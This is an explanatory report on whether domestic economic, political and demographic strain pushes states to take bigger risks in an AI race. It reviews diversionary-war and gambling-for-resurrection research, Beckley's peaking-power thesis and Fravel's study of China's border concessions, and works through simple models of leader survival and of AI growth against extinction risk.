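# Does domestic social strain make states more willing to gamble in an AI race?

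## What counts as social strain, and what counts as a gamble

An AI race is a competition between states to be first to build or use powerful artificial intelligence (AI), in which being careful can slow a state down. Writers on the subject usually mean the United States and China. Social strain is pressure inside a country, such as unemployment, unrest or demographic imbalance, that threatens its order or its leaders' hold on power. Almost no research directly tests whether strain makes governments take larger risks in an AI race. Political scientists have spent decades on the related question of whether leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad, and the arguments about AI draw heavily on their work.

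If domestic strain makes states take more risks with AI, then job losses or riots in one country are a safety problem for all the others. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call the loss of control over a very advanced AI system a "public cost", because it would threaten the rival as much as the developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point about humanity as a whole. There could also be a loop in which AI puts people out of work, the job losses add to the strain, and the strained government pushes AI harder. So far, there has been more fear of these job losses than actual losses. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) observed in June that public disquiet was running ahead of consequences, such as unemployment, that might never arrive.

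Definitions of the race vary. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) includes competition among companies as well as states in its list of AI risks, and Ferguson counts two separate races, one between a handful of firms and one between two superpowers. This report considers only the race between states, though firms do most of the building, which complicates the argument later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the United States and China are not really racing, despite talk of a race. It also separates governments that expect the winner to take everything from governments that see ordinary technological competition, where coming second means losing some trade and prestige. Leaders who see ordinary competition have much less to gain by gambling.

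### Whom strain threatens

Economic strain (unemployment, falling incomes, rising prices) hurts the population first, but it soon threatens the leader too. Paul Burke's *Economic Growth and Political Survival* (2011) estimates the size of this threat using data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001. Because political turmoil also damages growth, Burke used only the changes in growth caused by factors outside a country's politics, such as world commodity prices, the incomes of its export partners, rainfall and temperature. Leaders left office in about 16% of country-years. One extra percentage point of growth per head cut the chance of losing the leader in the following year by 1.1 percentage points, and the effect was about the same in democracies and autocracies. By that arithmetic, growth three points lower would raise the risk from 16% to a little over 19%, which is a real danger, though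 most leaders would stay in office. The estimate is also rough, since the weather measures gave no clear result when used alone.

Political strain means protests, strikes, separatism or splits inside the ruling group, and it helps to distinguish the leader from the regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* defines a regime as the basic formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and policies. Leaders often fall while the regime survives. After extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, replaced him and little else changed. In the autocracies that Geddes and colleagues recorded after the Second World War, only about 45% of leadership changes also brought down the regime.

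Regime insiders also remove dictators more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Street unrest may therefore matter to a dictator mainly because it can weaken the loyalty of generals and colleagues, and he might respond by watching them.

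Demographic strain builds much more slowly, over decades. It includes rapid ageing, a glut of young people without suitable work (an essay in Small Wars Journal points to jobless graduates in Europe and China), and a lopsided sex ratio, the number of males per 100 females. Where that ratio is high, some men, known in the literature as surplus men, cannot marry because their age group has too few women. These pressures may wear away public order, and with it the regime, but they seldom put a particular leader's job at risk in a given year, so they fit badly with an argument that depends on the leader's fear of losing office.

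The kinds of strain worsen one another. International Monetary Fund staff found that output is typically about one percentage point lower 18 months after the most serious outbreaks of unrest (*Social Unrest is Rising, Adding to Risks for Global Economy*, 2022). Unrest is also hard to measure. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2022) identifies it from spikes in press coverage of a country, a method that will tend to miss unrest the press doesn't cover.

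### What a government can gamble on

Gambling here means choosing a policy with a real chance of a very bad outcome over a safer one, for the sake of a possible large gain. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), a mathematical study of why leaders go to war, uses a stricter definition. Its "rational gamble" makes much better and much worse outcomes more likely without changing the average. This separates willingness to take risks from whether the gamble is a good one.

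A government can gamble in an AI race by using money, chips and electricity to speed up frontier development, the building of the most capable systems, before anyone knows how to control them. Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, is a different policy and usually less dangerous. A government can also gamble by loosening safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how policymakers and industry leaders, above all in the United States but also in China, use the image of an arms race to argue against regulation.

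A government can also put systems into use before testing them properly. The US Department of War (2026) came close to announcing this as doctrine in its AI strategy of 9 January. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the passage in which the department tells commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Navy adopted the same reasoning under the name "Wartime Approach". The department's stated reason is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. Trouble at home is not part of that reasoning, so the strategy is good evidence of a gamble but no evidence about strain.

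Lastly, a government can use force or sabotage against its rival, such as a cyberattack on data centres or a blockade of chip supplies. This is the form of gamble closest to diversionary war, a conflict that leaders start or escalate mainly to relieve political trouble at home. Secret sabotage fits the comparison less well, because a diversionary war is supposed to work through the rally effect, the short-lived rise in a leader's support during an international crisis, and the public can't rally in response to an attack it doesn't know about.

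A leader who adopts a risky policy is gambling only if they see the danger and accept it. A government that dismisses talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may spend heavily on frontier AI because it believes nothing terrible can happen. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake but not shown an appetite for risk. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside.

### Why being careful costs speed

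Safety work takes time because developers must test a system, release it in stages and sometimes stop. Roussel and colleagues call this work a tax on capability. An example adapted from the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows why the delay matters in a race. Two states each need 100 steps to reach a powerful system. A careful state takes one step a month and arrives after 100 months. A careless state skips the checks, takes one and a half steps a month and arrives after about 67 months, but its finished system has a 20% chance of failing and ruining both countries.

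If both states are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If one becomes careless, its chance of winning safely rises to 80% and the other's falls to zero, so the other becomes careless too. Each then has a 40% chance of winning, and both face a 20% chance of disaster.

The shortcut is more tempting when ruin is not much worse than defeat. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) imagines military leaders who accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons because they see a 99% chance of losing a war without them. The shortcut is also tempting because defeat by a rival looks like an immediate danger and an AI escaping control looks like a later one, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out.

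Caution does slow developers down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold after judging how capable its models had become at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But caution and competitiveness do not always conflict. Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, treats risk management as a core part of competing well. A country whose systems fail often may not stay ahead for long. If so, cutting corners is bad strategy, and the case against it does not depend on a theory of desperate leaders.

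### The links in the claim

The idea that strain makes states gamble in an AI race is four claims in a row:

1. Strain threatens the leader.
2. The threat changes the leader's appetite for risk.
3. The leader controls the decisions about AI.
4. The risk that the leader then takes is a risk in AI.

The claim fails if any one of its four links fails. If each link held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 24%.

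Burke's figures give decent support to a link between strain and whether a leader stays in office, at least for economic strain. It is far less clear whether strain makes leaders more willing to gamble. In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel describes two decades of statistical tests on domestic unrest and foreign conflict as mixed and often contradictory.

A US president who wanted faster frontier AI development would have to work through private firms such as OpenAI, which announced the August pause as its own decision. The president has much more control over safety rules and over which AI systems the armed forces use. The link between social strain and gambling therefore looks stronger for hasty deployment and deregulation than for frontier development, at least in the United States.

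Amy Oakes's *Diversionary War* (2012) treats leaders facing unrest as choosing among options that include war, repression, economic reform and intervention abroad, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. None of these is an AI policy, so a frightened leader could take a large risk with the police or the currency and leave the AI laboratories as they were.

### Appetite and options

Strain can produce a riskier policy in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is a change in appetite, meaning that the leader now prefers the riskier of two policies that were both available all along. Suppose a leader needs at least 40% support to stay in office. A safe policy would leave support at 50%, while a risky one has an even chance of leaving it at 30% or 70%, so the leader chooses the safe policy. If a recession lowers each of these outcomes by 15 points, the safe policy leaves support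 at 35% and guarantees removal, while the risky one leaves it at 15% or 55%, an even chance of survival. The same leader, still wanting only to stay in office, now takes the risk. Goemans and Fey build their model on this kind of threshold, and leaders in it seek risk when the likely outcome is bad for them and avoid it when the likely outcome is good.

Strain can also lead to a gamble by narrowing a leader's options, even if their appetite for risk stays the same. Burke notes that a weak economy makes it harder for a leader to provide services, keep up patronage and buy off opponents. A leader who would have paid for calm may no longer have the money and be left with only dangerous policies.

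Domestic strain can also remove risky options. A government short of money may be unable to pay for enormous data centres, and one whose troops are busy keeping order at home has fewer to send abroad. A desperate leader may therefore want to gamble but lack the means. Harvey Starr's *Opportunity and Willingness and the Nexus Between Internal and External Conflict* (1991) applies the concepts of opportunity and willingness to conflict within and between states, and they carry over to AI without much trouble. Telling them apart in a real case requires knowing which options the leader turned down, and governments rarely publish that.

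There are three main positions on the question. The first is that strain makes leaders gamble, because a leader who expects to lose office anyway has little more to lose if the gamble fails. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analysed this logic for war. The second is that strain makes leaders cautious, because a government with trouble at home wants calm abroad and cannot risk a visible disaster. The third is that the rivalry matters more than either effect, so the risks a state takes depend mostly on how close the race is and how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be.

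## The case that strain makes leaders gamble

Strain could make leaders gamble through any of several mechanisms. A foreign enemy may unite a divided public. A leader who is about to fall may have little left to lose. People may take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The leaders of a rising country whose growth has slowed may feel that they must act soon, and AI may look like the only way to restart growth or replace missing workers. Each mechanism requires a different kind of strain and would lead to a different kind of gamble, so evidence for one often doesn't support another.

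### A common enemy

The German sociologist Georg Simmel explained in *The Sociology of Conflict* (published in English in 1904) why an outside enemy should unite a group. In peacetime, people who dislike one another can share a state because each can go his own way. In a fight, the group has to concentrate its strength, so its members must either put up with one another or part for good. Simmel thought that foreign war was often a divided state's last means of overcoming its divisions, but he warned that it could also make them fatal. He saw the reverse among Protestants, who split into liberal and orthodox parties once their opponent stopped fighting them in earnest. He suggested that a group might therefore be wise to make sure it always had enemies.

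An enemy also helps a government silence its critics, since, as Simmel observed, groups at war tolerate very little dissent. In *Domestic Politics and War*, a 1988 survey, the political scientist Jack Levy quotes the historian Georges Michon, who believed that the backers of France's decision to fight in 1792 wanted war because it would give the government dictatorial powers and let it destroy its opponents. A government can also blame a bad economy on a rival's sanctions or cheating, whatever the real cause.

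Historians have found this motive in many wars. The best-known example is Russia's 1904 war with Japan, before which the Russian interior minister reportedly wanted "a short victorious war to stem the tide of revolution." Russia lost, and revolution followed in 1905. The historian Geoffrey Blainey doubted the evidence for the story, according to *Phê bình lý thuyết chiến tranh đánh lạc hướng* (Levy 2013), the Vietnamese translation of a 1989 chapter. The chapter also describes Richard Ned Lebow's study of 13 crises in which one state openly challenged a rival's commitments, hoping the rival would back down. Lebow could explain only five of them by the rival's apparent weakness, and he traced the others to leaders who were politically fragile at home and wanted a diplomatic success.

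A faction can also have this motive. Levy describes Lebow's view that one group at the Russian court pushed into Korea largely to undermine the finance minister, Sergei Witte. Today, an agency that wants money and influence could similarly talk up an AI race, even if the leader is not in trouble.

*War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) shows that conflict with outsiders can reduce conflict at home even without patriotic feeling. In its model, players belong to groups and divide their resources between producing things, fighting other groups and fighting within their own. Resources used against other groups are not available for internal fighting. In equilibrium, players choose enough conflict with outsiders to keep the peace at home.

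The American sociologist Lewis Coser argued in 1956 that an outside conflict unites a group only if the group already has some minimal cohesion and its members believe that the enemy threatens all of them. Otherwise the conflict makes the group's divisions worse. Levy complains that people who cite Coser often leave out these conditions. If Coser was right, diversion backfires beyond some level of strain, and Levy points out that nobody can test the theory properly without specifying that level. The historian Arno Mayer thought that leaders understood the danger and held back when tensions were acute or defeat was likely. If so, diversion should be most common under moderate strain, and a government on the edge of collapse should avoid it.

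An AI race has some advantages as a diversion. It need not kill anyone, the rival is easy to name, and a government can claim to be ahead with little risk of being contradicted. But it may not meet Coser's second condition. People who expect AI made in their own country to take their jobs may not see the foreign rival as the main threat, and a call to beat that rival could divide the public further. *Peace through Insecurity*, a statistical study, raises a more basic problem, which is that diversion is rational only if conflict changes a leader's chances of staying in office. Tests of whether troubled leaders start conflicts have given mixed results, and Oakes considers diversion at best an ineffective response to unrest.

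Leaders can also divert the public without taking any immediate risk. A president can praise national champions, denounce the rival and hold a summit on winning the race without shortening any safety tests. But the rhetoric is hard to take back, which creates danger later. Levy describes how leaders use nationalist myths for their own ends and then find that the myths have narrowed their choices, because the public now sees compromise as betrayal. A leader who has told voters for years that second place in AI means ruin will find it hard to explain a pause or a safety agreement with the rival.

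### Betting because the job is already lost

Gambling for resurrection is a bad bet made by a leader who expects to lose office anyway. Downs and Rocke traced it to the difficulty of supervising leaders. Citizens can't see everything the leader knew when deciding to fight, so they judge by results, keeping leaders who win and dismissing those who lose. Citizens would want this rule because it discourages reckless wars, but it also prolongs wars that are going badly. A leader who would lose office by making peace keeps fighting for the chance of a win, even after well-informed citizens would end the war.

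Downs and Rocke showed this for a failing war that is already under way. Their argument carries over most directly to a government that has staked its reputation on an AI programme and sees it going wrong. Using the argument to explain why a leader would start a reckless programme extends it beyond the case they studied.

Suppose that a leader in trouble has a 20% chance of keeping office under a cautious AI policy. The alternative is a reckless push, with rushed training and few checks, which has a 40% chance of success. After a success the leader survives with a probability of 90%, and after a failure with a probability of 5%. The leader's overall chance under the push is

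0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

That is almost twice 20%, so a leader who cares only about staying in office takes the gamble. A secure leader, with an 80% chance of staying in office under caution, turns it down, because even certain success would add only ten percentage points and this push will probably fail.

If success is worth +10 to the country, failure is worth −20, and caution leaves things as they are, the expected value of the push is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. The push raises the insecure leader's chance of survival by 19 points but leaves the country worse off on average.

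The conflict of interest also exists at chances of success other than 40%. With the other numbers fixed, the insecure leader takes any push with more than about an 18% chance of success, while the country benefits only above 67%. The secure leader is too cautious, refusing any push with less than an 88% chance, even one with a 75% chance that would benefit the country. Downs and Rocke were concerned with executives who do too little as well as those who do too much.

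Punishment can reverse the insecure leader's choice, but its effect depends on what triggers it. The push ends in failure and dismissal 57% of the time. If leaders dismissed after a reckless failure also faced a penalty, such as prison, that was as bad as losing a third of the value of office, the push would lose its advantage. In many autocracies, however, a fallen ruler risks prison, exile or death however he fell. That kind of penalty makes the gamble more attractive, because the push cuts the chance of dismissal from 80% to 61%, and that cut is worth more when dismissal is worse.

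Timing matters as much. If failures show at once but successes arrive only after the leader's next test of survival, a successful push gives the leader the same 20% chance of surviving as caution. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the leader prefers caution. The gamble becomes worthwhile again if only about a third of successes arrive in time. If successes show before the test and failures after it, the chance rises to 48%. AI may well fit this last pattern. Data centres, product launches and military demonstrations can all come before an election or a party congress, while a loss of control over a very advanced system would probably come later.

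Leaders have a personal reason to avoid the worst failures, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too. Suppose six of every 60 failures were of this kind. A leader who valued staying alive at a little more than three times the value of office would then decline the push. Most people presumably value their lives that highly, and nearly everyone cares about their family as well. Gambling for resurrection therefore explains rushed deployment, or a race towards a system that might embarrass the government, better than it explains a knowing gamble with extinction.

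The 90% is the shakiest number in the example because it depends on success in AI rescuing a leader whose troubles have other causes. If the trouble was unemployment, a breakthrough that automates office work could make it worse, and the leader would have taken a large risk for a success that didn't help.

Goemans and Fey reach a similar result without relying on secrecy, using a threshold model in which everyone knows the same things. They mention introducing a new weapon or strategy as one way a leader can create risk.

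Their historical case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. The German leadership was so desperate for an acceptable peace that it began unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain contributed to the decision by refusing to offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary, even though it knew how dangerous the submarines were. A rival can sometimes prevent such a gamble by offering a desperate leader a tolerable settlement, if it prefers the settlement to the risk.

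### The pain of losing

The first two mechanisms assume that leaders calculate. A third comes from psychology. *Prospect Theory* (1979), by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, reported that four in five people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost more on average. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and they take more risk to escape a loss than to secure a gain.

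If leaders are like this, strain makes them gamble because they judge conditions against what they are used to. A government used to 8% growth may experience 4% as a loss, even though another government would welcome it. This could apply even to a secure ruler who sees the country ageing or its prestige slipping, a kind of slow strain whose effects gambling for resurrection explains poorly.

There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The subjects were individuals answering hypothetical questions about modest sums, whereas AI policy is made by ministries, companies, advisers and committees, which may correct or reinforce one person's bias. Nobody can observe a government's reference point directly, and an analyst who chooses it after the event can make almost any decision look like an attempt to avoid a loss. Goemans and Fey predict the same observable behaviour from leaders who, they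 say explicitly, do not seek risk for psychological reasons. The clearest test of the psychological explanation would be a leader who is safe in office, faces a national loss and gambles anyway.

Kahneman and Tversky also found that the pattern reverses when probabilities are very small. Most of their subjects preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, the same preference that leads people to buy insurance. So the theory makes no single prediction about AI. It predicts that a leader who sees slower development as certain defeat by a rival will gamble, but that one who sees a small chance of catastrophe in going faster will accept a certain loss to avoid it. Much depends on which description the leader's advisers present.

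### The closing window

Strain can also affect a whole country's prospects. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, a Wilson Center paper, the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that the most dangerous states are peaking powers, rising states whose growth has slowed and which fear that their chances are shrinking. An interview in Tufts Now (2026) defines a rising power as one whose economy and armed forces grow much faster than the world average, so that it is quickly catching up with any country ahead of it. Fast growth raises such a country's ambitions and its citizens' expectations, and it frightens the neighbours. A long slowdown then threatens those ambitions and gives rivals an opening. A booming power can wait, and Beckley (2023) argues in *The Dangers of Peak China* that a declining one often has to retrench to stay solvent. A peaking power still has the means to act and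 now has a reason to act soon.

Beckley looked for great powers in the past 150 years that had grown by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more and then had a decade in which average growth fell by at least half. He found nearly a dozen, and reports that none of them quietly accepted slower growth. The United States in the late nineteenth century raised tariffs, built a large navy, fought Spain and took the Philippines. Russia put 170,000 troops into Korea and Manchuria. Germany and Japan turned to dictatorship and conquest between the world wars. France, after its post-war boom ended in the 1970s, repeatedly sent troops to its former African colonies. Russia, whose growth stalled after oil prices fell in 2009, pressed its neighbours to join a trade bloc, which caused a crisis in Ukraine that ended with Russia annexing Crimea.

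Beckley chooses cases by their growth, before looking at how they behaved, which is a sound method because it prevents picking only the wars that fit. But the paper defines expansion too broadly. It counts Japan in the 1970s, which bought foreign companies, acquired modern ships and aircraft, and patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. That puts buying a mining company, which is not much of a gamble, in the same category as the Japanese conquests of the 1930s. The paper also gives no matching list of fast-growing powers that did not slow down. Great powers expand fairly often, so a reader can't tell how much of the expansion would have happened anyway.

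Beckley's explanation of the violent cases puts less weight on the slowdown than his title suggests. Every power on his list slowed down. Imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia all turned to military coercion, and they shared an economy dominated by the state and foreign markets that were closing to them. Beckley thinks China today has the first feature and is acquiring the second. He reports that its growth fell from 15% in 2007 to 6% in 2019 while its government tightened control at home and used force more freely at sea. *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023), published in International Security, is the full academic version of the argument. In his summary of that article, he claims only that economic troubles drove China's expansion "at least partly".

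Critics dispute the argument on several grounds. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reviewed a book by Beckley and Hal Brands and welcomed its attention to a China that has stopped rising, but disputed its conclusion that the coming decade resembles the years before 1914 and 1941. *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, which compares Germany in 1914 with China in 2014, points out that today's international institutions strengthen domestic groups that favour open trade, and that nothing similar existed in 1914. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's aggressive policy came from the instability of its regime, but Marc Trachtenberg has criticised that thesis, and an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that discusses his critique notes that scholars still cannot settle the question after more than a century.

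China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* argues against basing policy on the assumption that China has peaked. If China's leaders don't believe it has peaked either, they have no reason to worry about losing their chance to act. Heath (2023), in *Could Beijing Risk a Diversionary War Against Taiwan?*, accepts that China is in trouble but thinks a weakened state will avoid large risks because it can no longer ask its people for the sacrifices great powers demanded in the world wars.

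Beckley's cases are also hard to use as evidence about domestic strain in particular, because a slowdown makes a government fear both its restless citizens and its growing weakness against rivals, and his cases don't separate the two fears. If leaders took risks mainly because they feared falling behind, they would have taken the same risks with a contented population. Levy had already suggested in 1988 that leaders who face both military decline and internal divisions may be especially willing to gamble on a war that could solve both problems.

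The closing window predicts haste in AI more clearly than the other mechanisms do. Beckley lists AI among the industries that China is trying to dominate, and a government that expects to be relatively weaker in 2035 has reason to want a decisive technology before then, even an unreliable one. American export controls on advanced chips could strengthen China's sense that time is short. Beckley advises the United States to treat the contest as a sprint of about a decade and to rely on tools that are available now. An American government that took his advice would also have reason to hurry, even if its voters were calm.

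### AI as the cure

AI could also appeal to a strained government because it might remove the strain. Beckley notes that a slowing power could invest in education or spend more on health care and pensions so that citizens save less, but such reforms are expensive, usually need higher taxes and take years to work. AI seems to offer growth without a political fight over reform, and a way to make up for a shrinking workforce. According to figures from Brands and Beckley that China Leadership Monitor quotes, China will lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million older people between 2020 and 2035.

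A shortage of workers is not a very good reason to race for the most capable AI. The shortage is mostly in the future, and Heath reports that about 20% of young people in China were unemployed through most of 2022. A government in that position might want to slow automation for a while. The remedy for a small workforce is largely wider use of AI, such as robots in factories and software in hospitals, which a country can have without racing to build the most capable systems. A shortage of workers leads to a dangerous frontier race only if the government believes that ordinary AI won't be enough. Writers who worry about surplus men expect them to cause violence or war and say little about growth.

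Still, a society could reasonably accept some danger in exchange for faster growth. The economist Charles Jones worked out how much danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run AI before stopping for good, after which consumption stays constant.

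One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by the fraction g. It also puts everything at risk with probability δ. To compare the two, Jones uses v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If a year of life is worth as much as six years of average consumption, v is 6, which is roughly his figure for the United States. Another year is worth the danger as long as

g > δ × v, or equally g/δ > v.

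With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. That is more than v's starting value of 6, so society should start. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra goods matter less to them, and society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| What each further doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Years of AI before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
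|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In the first row, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for enormous wealth. The accepted risk is much lower in the other rows, which differ only in the assumption about how much rich people gain from becoming richer. Jones also finds that society should accept considerably more risk if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes, because it is then weighing the deaths AI might cause against those it might prevent. This finding could matter to an ageing country.

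In the model, an ordinary recession is not a good reason to accept more danger. If consumption falls by 5%, society should run AI for about half a year longer in every row of the table, just long enough to make up the lost ground. A lasting slowdown is a better reason. The simple version assumes no growth without AI, but if the economy would grow anyway, roughly only the extra growth counts as a gain. Suppose again that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. A country that would otherwise grow by 6% gains four points, less than the six needed to justify the risk, so it should leave the technology alone. If its normal growth falls to 2%, it gains eight points and should go ahead. Poverty is also a reason to accept more risk. A country with a third of American consumption and the same tastes as in the first row would run AI for about 51 years, while the United States would stop after 40,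 so two sensible governments could disagree about when the race should end.

This gives a rough way to tell the mechanisms apart. A government that speeds up AI after years of falling growth may be doing what its citizens would want if they understood the odds, while one that speeds up after a bad year or a wave of protests is probably acting for some other reason, such as keeping its leader in power.

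Even the first government may be making others worse off, because extinction would kill everyone while the growth might go mainly to the country that ran the risk. If a country has a sixth of the world's people and everyone values life as Americans do, the gamble is worthwhile for its own citizens only if g/δ is above 6. If everyone's lives count but the gains stay at home, g/δ must be above 36. At 10% growth and a 1% risk, it is 10, which is enough for the country's own citizens but not for the world as a whole.

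## The case that strain makes leaders cautious

A leader in trouble at home may want to avoid conflict abroad. Protesters and disloyal generals are more urgent than a foreign rival, and dealing with them leaves a government less money, fewer troops and less time for anything else. If most troubled leaders behave this way, strain should make states more willing to compromise and slower to spend on technology that is years away.

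### Giving up land for quiet borders

Fravel made this case in a 2005 article on China's borders, *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*. Regime insecurity is a government's fear of being overthrown or of losing control of part of its territory. A government that disputes land with a neighbour can threaten force, offer to divide the land, or keep up its claim and do nothing. Doing nothing is usually safest, because wars can go badly and giving up land angers people at home. But an open dispute spoils relations with the neighbour, which matter more during a rebellion, because the neighbour can shelter the rebels or close the border to them. A government facing mass protests may instead want trade, or one less problem abroad. Fravel argues that a threatened government will therefore give up land in return for help, and calls the result a "diversionary peace".

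China has had 23 territorial disputes since 1949. It offered to compromise in 17 of them and settled 15 that way, usually receiving less than half of the contested land. Fravel compared the dates of these offers with the dates of China's domestic crises.

| Crisis in China | Neighbours that later settled | China's approximate share of the disputed land |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma, Nepal | 18%, 6% |
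| Aftermath of famine, and unrest in Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan | 40%, 29%, 60%, none |
| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Soviet Union (eastern border), Laos, Vietnam | 52%, 50%, 50% |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | 22%, 32%, 4% |

The North Korean figure covers only a crater lake, the Soviet figure only river islands, and the Tajik figure only the Pamir mountains. China made no new offers between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s.

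China's offer to settle its border with Burma closely followed a crisis in Tibet. Talks had stalled in early 1957 because China would not accept Burma's demands over four areas. By early 1959 perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of Tibet outside two towns and the main roads, and the Tibetan border was almost undefended. In August, Chinese troops chasing rebels south fought Indian soldiers. Two weeks later Mao Zedong and the Politburo decided to seek a negotiated border with India, and by the end of September Premier Zhou Enlai had written to Burma's prime minister to reopen their talks. The two governments signed a preliminary agreement in January 1960, in which China accepted many of the demands it had refused in 1957. Burma kept a strategic highway and a salt mine. China got permission for limited operations in Burma against the remains of the Chinese Nationalist army, and Nepal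 allowed similar operations against Tibetan rebels. The Chinese army wrote in regulations that May that a stable south-western border required stability both inside and outside the country.

These concessions helped China to crush the revolt, and Fravel is careful to say that peaceful behaviour abroad need not have a benign source.

Some of the record doesn't fit this argument. China made three compromises with no domestic crisis behind them, and it made none during the Cultural Revolution of the late 1960s. Fravel explains the second exception by noting that China's own leaders had started the chaos and that the foreign ministry had partly stopped working. The events of 1962 are harder to explain. China was just emerging from a famine that had killed 20 to 30 million people, and within a few months it conceded land to North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan and attacked India. Fravel describes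 the attack as a way to force India into talks it had refused. That may be right, but a badly strained government still chose to start a war. China also offered nothing over Taiwan or three disputed island groups, however bad things were at home.

China might also have made its concessions to gain friends against a foreign enemy. Fravel replies that the offers to Burma and Nepal came while China's relations with the Soviet Union were still cordial, before the Soviets withdrew their experts in July 1960. The argument continued in *Structural Sources of China's Territorial Compromise*, an exchange between Wolf and Fravel (2006). A study of one country can't settle whether strain makes leaders cautious, and China is unusual in having restless minorities along most of its land border. Fravel presents his study as a test of whether the idea is plausible, and adds a few cases from elsewhere, such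 as Iraq's 1975 compromise with Iran, which helped Iraq crush a Kurdish rebellion.

Similar bargains are possible in an AI race if the rival has something that the troubled government needs, as Burma did when it could let Chinese troops cross the border. The United States could offer China lower tariffs or more chips, and China might offer limits on frontier development or shared safety tests. But leaders who think that AI will decide their country's standing in the world may refuse to compromise on it, as China refused to compromise on Taiwan despite domestic strain.

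Beckley's cases of peaking powers don't separate a government's fear of its own citizens from its fear of falling behind its rivals, but Fravel's later work helps distinguish their effects. In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2007) found that most of China's uses of force in territorial disputes followed a decline in its bargaining power against the other side. In these disputes, then, threats at home usually led China to make concessions, while growing weakness against a rival usually led it to use force. A slowdown that produces both fears could push a government toward either response.

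### What happens to leaders who fall

In *Peace through Insecurity*, Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans tested the link between insecurity and conflict on many more countries, using data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries from 1919 to 1992. Insecurity may cause crises, but crises may also make leaders lose office, so a simple comparison would mix up the two effects. Chiozza and Goemans therefore first estimated each leader's risk of losing office and chance of starting a crisis from facts such as the type of regime, economic growth and the leader's age. They then tested how the estimated risk of losing office affected whether leaders started crises, and how the estimated chance of starting a crisis affected whether they lost office.

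Chiozza and Goemans found that the leaders most at risk of losing office were the least likely to start a crisis. Autocrats at low risk started one in about 2.4% of years, compared with about 0.8% for those at high risk. For democratic leaders, the figures were 2.8% and 0.9%. They also found no rally effect, since a high chance of starting a crisis went with a greater risk of losing office. These findings count against both diversionary war and gambling for resurrection. However, victory roughly halved a leader's risk of removal, which supports the part of the gambling argument that says a successful gamble would help a leader stay in office.

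The study's results on economic growth are more relevant to strain. Growth made leaders more secure in office, and more secure leaders started more crises. But growth also made crises less likely in other ways, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If slumps have the opposite effects, a slump makes leaders more cautious by threatening their jobs but also makes conflict more likely in some other way, so its overall effect is close to zero. The study is good evidence that insecure leaders are cautious, but much weaker evidence that strained countries are cautious.

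The method also assumes that some facts, such as a leader's age, affect the risk of losing office but not the willingness to start a crisis, which is doubtful. And insecure leaders might start few crises because foreign governments see that they want a diversion and avoid giving them an opportunity. If so, the low number of crises partly reflects the rivals' caution. That caution wouldn't slow an AI race in the same way, because a nervous government can hurry its own AI laboratories without any provocation from a rival.

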